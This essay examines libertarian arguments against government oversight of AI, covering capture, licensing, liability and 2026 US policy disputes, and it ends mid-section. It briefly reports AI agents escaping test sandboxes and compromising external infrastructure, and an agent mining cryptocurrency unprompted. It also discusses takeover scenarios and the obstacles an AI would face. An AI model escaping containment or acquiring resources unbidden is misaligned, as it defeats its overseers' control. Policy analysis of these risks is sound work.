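# Libertarian objections to government oversight of AI, and the risk of politicised regulators

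## What libertarians object to, and the forms state control of AI can take

Libertarians who object to government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) oppose giving a state body power over the companies that build AI systems. They expect officials to know too little to judge in advance which systems are dangerous. They expect the regulator to gradually come to favour the large firms it deals with, which economists call regulatory capture. They also expect whoever holds office to politicise the regulator by using its powers to reward allies and punish opponents. Defenders of oversight reply that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control, and that competing firms will not do enough to prevent either.

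Both sides of the debate can cite a 2026 case from the United States. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to place its two newest models under export restrictions. Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals use them, and it responded by closing them to everyone. The government acted on evidence that users could bypass one model's safeguards and extract information about security weaknesses in websites. Kevin Frazier, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law in Singling Out Anthropic's Latest Models* (2026) that other developers also offered models with advanced hacking abilities, and that equal treatment would mean sending them letters too.

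Five months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a law that would give the government more power over companies like his. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of the whole industry. After mandatory tests, the government could block a model's commercial release, or even a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Tosin Akintola, in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide Which AI Models Reach the Market* (2026), replied that Amodei had a short memory, since the administration had already made arbitrary and secret decisions of this kind against Anthropic. Amodei had anticipated this charge and asked for a well-defined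 administrative process, but Akintola objected that he never defined "unacceptable risk". The government could use the same power to stop a model from a company the president dislikes, and much of the dispute is about whether a statute can prevent that while still letting the government stop dangerous models.

### Libertarians and classical liberals

A libertarian holds that state coercion needs strong justification and should mainly protect people and property from harm by others. A classical liberal shares the distrust of state power but accepts more public functions, so long as they follow general rules that everyone can know beforehand. Frazier's complaint about the June letter is a classical liberal one. He asks whether the government published the rule before applying it, whether officials had clear legal authority, and whether they treated like cases alike. A government could pass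 all these tests and still regulate AI heavily, so neither label predicts what a person thinks of a particular AI law.

Some writers reject all AI-specific law, or almost all of it. In *Freedom First*, the lawyer Marc Friedman (2026) grants that AI systems produce biased results and make fraud and surveillance easier, but argues that the law already covers these harms. Fraud statutes cover deception by machine, employment law applies to discriminatory hiring tools, and the victim of a defamatory deepfake can sue. He argues that anyone who wants a new restriction must show that it is necessary, narrow and unlikely to concentrate power. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, defends the same position on the grounds that forecasts of technology are so unreliable that judges who settle disputes as they arise will do better than legislators who write rules in advance.

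The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, takes a stronger position in *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*. It criticises even the White House's own plan for a national framework and identifies "government itself" as the real AI problem. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* also opposes a single national rule. It cites broadcasting as a precedent, arguing that federal licensing of frequencies left three networks dominant until cable television grew up beyond the regulator's reach. In fact, the Federal Communications Commission asserted authority over cable in the 1960s and held it back for years, which supports the complaint about regulators but undermines the claim that cable escaped them.

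Others in the same tradition would allow regulation under certain conditions. An earlier CEI paper, *Rules for Robots*, accepts it where current law is inadequate and there is a substantial market failure, which means roughly that people would pay to meet a need but private exchange leaves it unmet. Officials would have to show that the problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them. The paper treats human extinction through AI as hypothetical, but concedes that such risks would probably call for more aggressive measures than everyday risks.

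Dean Ball is more open to regulation. He wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a largely hands-off programme, and calls himself a classical liberal. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* reports that he says he "opposes literally almost all AI regulation", but also that he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, wrote an article supporting guardrails against catastrophic risk. Several former allies denounced him as a turncoat. Ball regards the state as a "tragic necessity", to be tolerated because we cannot conceive of a civilisation without one. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that such guardrails would bind.

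### The dangers oversight is meant to meet

The most familiar danger is that someone will use a capable model to cause harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws and which Anthropic at first shared only with selected partners. He expects biological risks to follow. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball doubts most claims that AI threatens human survival but finds it plausible that an AI system could design a weapon able to wipe out humanity. He favours strong biosecurity protections for that reason.

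Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot correct or stop it. Small versions have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, escaped their sealed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks that summer. These incidents are not the catastrophe that some researchers fear, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people never regain control, but they make containment problems harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

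People's views on regulation probably depend more on how likely they think the large version is than on their political philosophy. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, told Ball that this was perhaps the best single predictor of someone's opinions on AI governance. Ball thinks the scenario is unlikely because work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) has gone better than many researchers would have guessed a decade ago, and because useful knowledge will stay scattered. A semiconductor manufacturer, for example, will insist that an AI agent working in its factory share nothing with competitors, so no single system will come to know everything. This argument about scattered knowledge addresses the risk of one all-knowing system, and has less force against many separate systems that fail in the same way.

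The remaining danger is private concentration of power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argued in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a handful of companies control the best models, the largest datasets and the computing equipment a rival would need. He wrote that companies with that reach and their own political biases can shift public opinion on a large scale. He wants rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. Friedman shares the fear but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he expects two or three dominant firms to help draft any rules and then use them for protection.

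Compact's article directs this criticism at classical liberals in particular. They defend private enterprise as a protection against overbearing government, while leading figures in AI say that they may be building something with the power of a world government. Amodei worries about states as well as firms, because a fully automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Anyone who proposes oversight therefore has to explain who would hold the overseer accountable.

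### From the courtroom to state ownership

People who agree about one form of state involvement in AI disagree about another, so the word "regulation" is too broad for this argument. The forms below are listed roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Form | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and general law | Applies ordinary law once someone alleges harm | Lawsuits against chatbot developers over users' suicides |
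| Disclosure | Makes developers publish safety procedures and report serious incidents | California's law SB 53 |
| Government testing | Examines models for dangerous abilities | Voluntary tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office |
| Licensing | Forbids building or release until an authority approves | The Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft |
| Equity stake | Owns part of a company through shares | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for half-ownership of large AI companies |
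| Nationalisation | Owns the company | Britain's takeover of its coal mines in 1947 |

Every libertarian camp accepts courts and general law, but critics outside those camps doubt that these are enough. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy site, accuses the industry's advocates of telling legislators that existing law is sufficient while its lawyers tell judges that the same law was never designed for AI and does not apply. If courts agree with the lawyers, Friedman's list of available remedies would be much shorter. Lawsuits also come only after an injury, and no award of damages would repair an engineered pandemic, which is why Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

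The camps disagree about mandatory disclosure. Ball likes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have converged on similar transparency rules, as he explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and he values the states as places to experiment. Anthropic backed all three laws. Amodei says the company began with transparency because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. Friedman's burden of proof leaves little room for new duties of this sort. The Cato Institute's position is somewhere between these. In comments on one bill, it warned that mandatory disclosure, combined with "voluntary" standards and eager auditors, could push developers to suppress lawful speech. It proposed amending the bill so that the duties ignore viewpoint and cover only a short list of catastrophic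 harms.

Some of the same people warily accept government testing, so long as it stays voluntary. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, wrote in the Washington Examiner that a light touch still allows the government to act, but means avoiding rigid rules before anyone understands a technology's benefits. By August 2026 he had a different complaint, that the White House reportedly meant to keep its testing framework secret. *Cato's Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* (2026) quotes him asking how the public could learn anything about a model's safety from tests whose content and results nobody publishes. Publishing both would meet most of this objection.

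Libertarian opposition becomes general when the state proposes licensing. Friedman calls licensing prior restraint, the term American lawyers use for censorship before publication. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration that begins by demanding safeguards against cyber weapons could go on to demand changes to what a model may express. Amodei's plan comes close to licensing. In his June version, a qualified third party would test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He accepts that the law must also guard against political favouritism.

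Approval can become compulsory in practice even if no law requires it, which makes it a de facto licence. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, sees such a licence in the testing scheme that a presidential order set up in June 2026 for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. The order describes the tests as voluntary, but Londoño argues that no developer can safely decline them after the export restrictions on Anthropic. Although he opposes licensing, he notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, at least works under limits set by Congress, gives reasons and hears appeals. He finds the informal system worse in those respects and asks Congress for a statute confined to significant risks. For him, the degree of discretion, meaning officials' freedom to decide without a published rule, can matter more than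 how far down the table a measure is.

The camps agree again in opposing state ownership of AI companies. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the company, and "soft" nationalisation, through equity stakes or shared profits. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that once the government holds shares, the only remaining dispute is over who uses the power and for what.

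### The American agencies and federal policy

Four federal bodies matter most to the American disputes:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.
- The Commerce Department, of which CAISI is a part, also controls exports of sensitive technology.
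- The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, buys and uses AI for the armed forces.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within that department, intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect classified networks.

These bodies do not always follow the same policy. Sam Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, observed in May that the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the NSA installed it on classified ones.

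President Biden set the first broad federal policy on advanced AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it did not create a licence. According to an article in Lawfare, every model then in existence fell below that threshold. Critics still thought the president had gone too far without Congress. In March 2024, Thierer testified at a House hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI" and urged legislators to treat AI as they had treated the internet in the 1990s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Within days he signed another, quoted by the Cato Institute, that called for removing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

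Congress has yet to replace the order with a comprehensive statute. Andrew Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that legislation had largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, would take over both chambers in January 2027. Any bill will then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce a modest law. He wants the compromise to include limits on the state. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that Washington's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that setting them is as urgent as regulating the companies.

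## The argument that regulators cannot know enough to decide in advance

Many libertarians who oppose licensing begin with what a licensing office could know. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge needed to judge a new technology lies scattered among many people, and much of it appears only when people try the technology out.
2. An authority that must decide before release therefore lacks most of that knowledge.
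3. The public blames officials for harm from products they approved, but rarely notices the benefits of products they refused.
4. So a system of prior approval will block or delay too much.

This argument does not depend on officials being corrupt or partisan. It is also a much weaker objection to courts, because they act after someone has learned what went wrong.

### From Hayek to permissionless innovation

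The premise about scattered knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) asks how an economy can use facts that no single person possesses. One example is the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, using what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He argued that a planning board cannot gather such knowledge, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter and because the circumstances keep changing. Prices let people respond to those changes without a central planner. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

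Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy and did not discuss safety rules. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, built a general technology policy on similar ideas. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants a restriction in advance must show why the experiment cannot go on. He wrote that societies learn by using things, including from their mistakes. One of his examples is 23andMe's $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the FDA ordered the company to stop marketing health information with the test, and later allowed only a limited version.

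Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that new technologies should wait until their developers can prove they will cause no harm. Few defenders of precaution would accept that definition, since no developer could meet such a standard. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe the principle as considering possible harms and acting before full certainty, and they object that policymakers in the United States and Britain portray it as Luddism. Thierer's case is much weaker against their version, because a regulator who followed it could demand tests for one specific danger and let everything else through.

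John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to AI in 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing agency. In *AI's Future*, published in Law & Liberty, he argues that officials would be too cautious because the public would blame them for licensing a troublesome product but would hardly notice if they turned away a company with a great invention. He adds that delay can also lead to deaths. Had Covid struck twenty years earlier, he argues, vaccines and treatments would have arrived more slowly because researchers would not have had the AI they used.

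McGinnis is right that if a delay prevents an accident but also postpones a medicine, both should be counted. But McGinnis overstates the Covid example, because the vaccines owed more to years of earlier work on messenger RNA and to large government purchases than to AI. Licensing of the kind Amodei proposes would also not have applied to most of the specialised software of 2020. Delay does become more harmful, however, as general models take on more scientific work.

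### How far the premises hold

Hayek limited his claim about scattered knowledge. He allowed that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that this merely shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Some questions about AI are scientific in this sense. Specialists can run a controlled test of whether a model helps a novice to grow a dangerous virus, and nobody would want the public to find out by trial and error. But how farmers, accountants and schoolteachers will use the same model depends on scattered knowledge, and no regulator will foresee it. The argument is therefore much stronger against an authority that must decide whether a model is good for society than against one that tests for a few named dangers.

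Prices also carry less information in the market for AI than in the market for tin. If a model slightly raises the risk of an epidemic, most of the people in danger neither buy nor sell it, so the developer learns nothing about them from the subscription price.

There is good evidence that the American government currently lacks the knowledge to decide in advance. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024), editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote that she did not know AI's future and was confident only that nobody else did either. She asked why politicians should find the way forward before the best technologists did. McGinnis predicted that any detailed safety code would soon be out of date, that agencies would struggle to hire experts at AI salaries, and that officials would fall back on a vague standard. Something like this happened in 2026. Dean Ball wrote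 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know what a developer must do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos. Bailey (2026) wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, that the country had no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier models.

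However, if nobody knows enough to decide in advance, neither do the developers. McGinnis remarks that ChatGPT surprised even its creators. The case for leaving the decision to developers then has to rest on how quickly they can correct a mistake after release, rather than on foresight. A handful of companies also hold most of what is known about frontier models, and a law could make them show it to inspectors. Bailey also complains that the United States has no institution built to measure the risk or act on it, but that is at least as good a reason to create one as to give up on the idea.

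The premise about blame describes a tendency, and people harmed by delay can push against it once they know who they are. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental drugs, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. The Right to Try movement, which Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* praises, later challenged, state by state, the rule that dying patients must wait for the FDA's permission. Most people who would benefit from a future AI system don't know that they would. But the AI companies know what they stand to lose, and they have the money to lobby politicians.

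### Nuclear power and thalidomide

At a Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023, senators and witnesses proposed the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency. Mangu-Ward notes that Altman called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy". Opponents of licensing cite the same regulator as a warning, arguing that it guarded against reactor accidents but left the public exposed to coal smoke, a larger danger that drew less attention. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. Coal supplied much of the power instead, and its smoke killed people every year. The country's worst civilian reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, caused no detectable deaths.

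There is disagreement about how much the regulator caused the decline. Changes to the rules during construction forced builders to redo finished work. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose sharply around 1980, and American firms kept building plants to different designs. France and South Korea also licensed their reactors, and both built large fleets to a few standard designs, so licensing does not necessarily stop an industry from growing, although the American system may have done much to stop the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

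Defenders of prior approval can cite thalidomide. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in some 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to approve it, and it never went on general sale there.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide deformed fetuses when she asked the company to show, among other things, that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had seen thin data and then a report of nerve damage in adults. Her case is a problem for the knowledge argument because, when the applicant carries the burden of proof, the official only has to recognise that evidence is missing, which is far easier than foreseeing the harm. An inspector who cannot predict what an AI model will do can still see that its developer never tested whether it helps people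 make pathogens.

Critics of the FDA mostly attack the law that Congress passed in 1962 in response to thalidomide. The agency could already keep unsafe drugs off the market under a 1938 law, and the new law made companies prove that their drugs also worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, with no clear improvement in their quality. Other researchers replied that the fall began before 1962 and happened in other countries too. Nobody can observe the medicines that companies never developed, so the argument has gone on for fifty years. Both sides can accept that Kelsey was right to hold out for evidence of safety, and AI licensing confined to safety would resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 one.

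### When the harm is too large to pay for

Trial and error works only if people can recover from their errors. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, observe that American governments have usually acted after a disaster. The federal government created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late with a system more intelligent than people, because it might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

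Correction can also come too late for slower harms. The blogger alont recalls in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* that companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Workers at the plants died, the industry hired scientists to vouch for leaded petrol's safety, and regulators only began to phase it out in the 1970s. Joel Thayer similarly argues in the Washington Examiner that late regulation of social media let a few companies entrench themselves.

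Libertarians usually answer that a firm which must pay for the harm it does will take care to avoid it. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the harm occurs, the company can pay for at most 5% of it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | 1% of $1 trillion | $10 billion |
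| Most the company can pay | Its entire value | $50 billion |
| Expected liability | 1% of $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

The company faces one twentieth of the expected cost of its decision. A $3 billion safety measure that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off, but it would save the company only $0.5 billion, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. Heavier damages would not change this, because the company would already lose everything in bankruptcy. A company worth $1 trillion would face the full cost in this example, which is a problem for anyone who wants many small developers. Liability would also fail if a catastrophe killed everybody, because no one would be left to sue.

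Executives have other reasons to be careful, since the disaster would also affect them and their families. But they have less reason to hold back if each expects a competitor to take the same risk anyway.

One libertarian answer is compulsory insurance. An insurer covering the whole trillion would charge the company at least $10 billion. The developer would learn from the premium about a cost that falls on strangers, as buyers of tin learn about scarcity from its price in Hayek's example. But an insurer willing to sell the policy would be hard to find. American reactor operators must buy insurance and pay into a common pool after a serious accident, but the two together provide only about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a price, and if they all refuse to offer cover, requiring developers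 to buy it would amount to a ban.

The other answer is a rule confined to catastrophes. Thierer's "anti-catastrophe principle" accepts precaution against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and his examples are restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. His checklist also favours precaution where the harm is highly probable, which a 1% chance is not. Yet he wants officials to weigh costs against benefits, and they would then have to count the same 1% chance as a $10 billion cost. Liability fails worst for improbable disasters on this scale, so a catastrophe rule that excluded them would miss much of its purpose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would prioritise existential risks once someone shows that the danger is large enough, which raises the question of how anyone could show it beforehand.

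### Dean Ball's doubts about extinction

Ball opposes ambitious AI regulation for now, though he concedes much to its supporters. Speaking to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years, meaning AI well beyond human ability, at 80 to 90%. He granted that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and said that government is best placed to handle them. He opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, but supported SB 53 the next year, partly because of the abilities of newer "reasoning" models. He argues that early rules are hard to undo, and that they might guard against rogue AI while making it harder to publish open models, which he thinks could keep a few companies from becoming too powerful.

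Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, both when he gave that interview and when he published his main essay on the subject, "2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", in 2026. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, announced that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July and remain a non-resident fellow of the foundation. His new team works on the company's frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He set out these views before he took the job, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in them.

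Besides the progress on alignment and the scattered knowledge described earlier, Ball relies on the limits of intelligence. In Hyperdimensional he writes that the returns to intelligence are very high, but not infinitely high. He argues that some systems are so complex that even the cleverest observer can only learn what they will do by letting them run. An enormously intelligent child raised by Aristotle would not have invented modern science. To take over the world, an AI would need to raise capital, manage systems it could not predict, obtain secrets that nobody can deduce, and keep getting past human checks. Ball thinks the combination makes extinction "highly unlikely". His reasoning is close to Hayek's argument about planning boards, applied to a machine.

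Ball's critics answer that an AI would only have to be better than the people opposing it, not all-knowing. alont takes the obstacles one at a time and argues that money and secrets are both obtainable. An experimental agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being told to, and nine engineers at the chipmaker TSMC secretly photographed confidential designs. These cases show that people or weak AI systems can get past single obstacles, but they do not refute Ball's claim, which is about getting past all of them together.

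*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises a better objection. It describes a future in which people have already put AI in charge of laboratories, armed forces and infrastructure. Most of the obstacles Ball identifies would then be gone before any conflict began, and he himself expects AI to become deeply embedded in critical infrastructure.

In a review of a book by two MIRI researchers who predict human extinction, Lawfare lists three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Ball has offered answers to the first two, but there is not yet conclusive evidence for them. Accepting his answers would not fix the liability problem either. If the chance of disaster in the worked example were one in a thousand, expected harm would fall to $1 billion and expected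 liability to $50 million, so the company would still face only a twentieth of the cost.

### Permission to compute and to publish

Some libertarians would object to licensing even if regulators knew everything. They regard running calculations on one's own computer and publishing the results as ordinary liberties that should not require permission. Montana put a version of this view into law in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, which requires the state to show a compelling interest before it restricts private use of computing. The usual reply is that the liberty to take risks does not include imposing them on strangers, a principle most libertarians accept in other fields.

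The American argument about publishing depends on the First Amendment, and the courts have left much of it unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. A trial court agreed that source code, the form programmers read, is speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, which only machines read. The court then withdrew that decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Two other appeals courts have since held, in *Junger* (2000) and *Corley* (2001), that the First Amendment protects code as expression, but that judges may also consider what the code does.

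A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which nobody reads. Opponents reply that function and expression cannot be separated in a machine whose function is to produce language. They can add that the Supreme Court also protects people's right to receive speech. Mark and Scher think that text people create with a model is probably protected.

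If a court found that speech was at stake, requiring approval before release would count as a prior restraint. Judges almost never allow the government to suppress a particular publication. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which it failed to do in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers. A judge did block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. Licensing schemes face an easier test. They need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing model releases could survive, but that a scheme to classify AI research would probably have to meet the harder test without any past AI catastrophe to cite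 as evidence.

The requirement for clear standards raises the knowledge problem again. McGinnis expects any safety standard for AI to be vague, and vagueness is one of the main reasons courts strike down licences to speak. A law that specified a measurable danger, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, would be easier to defend than one that let officials refuse any model whose risk they found unacceptable.

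## Regulatory capture: when the industry steers its regulator

A regulator that knew enough to judge AI models could still judge them in the companies' favour. Libertarians usually explain this with public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people with their own interests. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the explanation in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. *Law Proofing the Future* applies it to AI and quotes his thesis that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry".

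### Why the industry organises and the public does not

Stigler built on *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule lets five companies raise their prices, costing each of 100 million customers $5 a year. The customers lose $500 million between them, and each company gains $100 million. Each company can afford many lobbyists to defend the rule. A customer won't spend a weekend fighting over $5, especially since they would benefit just as much from a repeal if they did nothing.

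Stigler argued that established companies tend to prefer control over who may enter their industry to a subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American cities and had not admitted a new major airline since 1938. Politicians supply this protection because the industry can deliver the votes and campaign money they need. None of this requires bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that capture often works through officials' dependence on the industry's expertise and their movement between government and company jobs.

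The theory explains why the airlines were protected for so long better than it explains why that protection ended. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition, although most of the large airlines objected. Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied the 1962 drug law, had by then amended Stigler's account, arguing that officials stop short of giving an industry everything it wants because angry customers also vote. On this view, capture is a matter of degree and weakens when the public starts paying attention.

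*Law Proofing the Future* predicts that capture will be worse in AI than in most industries, because officials have to ask the companies both how the technology works and how they are using it. The largest companies can then describe their own procedures as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer staff or different designs will struggle to copy them. The regulator's ignorance, which worried Hayek's followers, therefore also makes capture more likely, because the obvious way for a regulator to learn is from the firms it regulates.

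### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that want protection from competitors rarely ask for it openly. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then working at the Federal Trade Commission, described how they can get it without asking. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists, and the two groups never had to meet.

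R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The investor Marc Andreessen did the same in 2023, and described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if licensing shut out start-ups and free, openly published models. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, include the firm among corporate actors whose warnings about capture seem self-serving.

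A company that wants no rules at all can also benefit from principled libertarians, much as bootleggers benefited from Baptists. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named "the permissionless innovation framework", which Thierer did most to popularise, as an example of the rhetoric companies use to oppose regulation.

Yandle's story explains how a bad rule can pass, but it cannot show that a particular rule is bad. A ban on selling contaminated meat gives careful butchers an advantage over careless ones, but it is still a good rule. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, likewise argued that some safety rules are not capture and that some of the smaller challengers were asking for them too.

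In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which Longterm Wiki summarises, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. Captured safety rules could entrench those firms and put unjust barriers in front of small developers. He also reviews several proposed remedies and finds them inadequate. The summary cites surveys in which 62 to 79% of people support regulating AI. Metcalf treats this support as a reason to take care over how governments make the rules. In Yandle's terms, it means that firms seeking rules for their own gain (bootleggers) would easily find sincere supporters of regulation (Baptists). But Metcalf is predicting the effects of captured rules, and few binding AI rules had existed long enough for anyone to observe them.

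### What a fixed cost does to small firms

The barrier critics mention most often is the cost of compliance. Many of these costs are roughly fixed, since a company needs lawyers, auditors and a safety team whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue |
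|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5 million | 0.005% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% |

The largest company earns $5 million in under half an hour, while the smallest needs three months and might close or sell itself to a larger competitor. A market leader could therefore gain an advantage from the rule whether its support was sincere, cynical or both.

A legislature can avoid most of this by exempting small firms. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall only on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. LawAI (2025) similarly argued that SB 1047, the earlier California bill, and New York's RAISE Act had dealt with the worry about small start-ups. The economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that compliance costs matter at the frontier, and thought that using regulation to keep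 out newcomers made no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

That reply works well for laws that cover only the most expensive models. It is weaker for licensing, where the main burden may be delay. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits six months for approval, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Companies can also lobby over exemptions. Another interviewee described companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

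*Law Proofing the Future* cites California's 2018 privacy law as a real example. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through a statute to head it off. Lobbyists supplied wording that softened the statute's requirements. The article argues that large firms could absorb the costs while smaller ones would leave the market. However, the statute exempted most businesses with revenue under $25 million, and the lobbyists' clearest success was getting a weaker law than the voters might have passed. Stigler's theory is mainly about rules that are too strict for newcomers, but here the industry also gained from a rule that was too lenient on the industry.

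### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence American policy. They define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a bad rule that no company sought is not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies successfully lobbied for.

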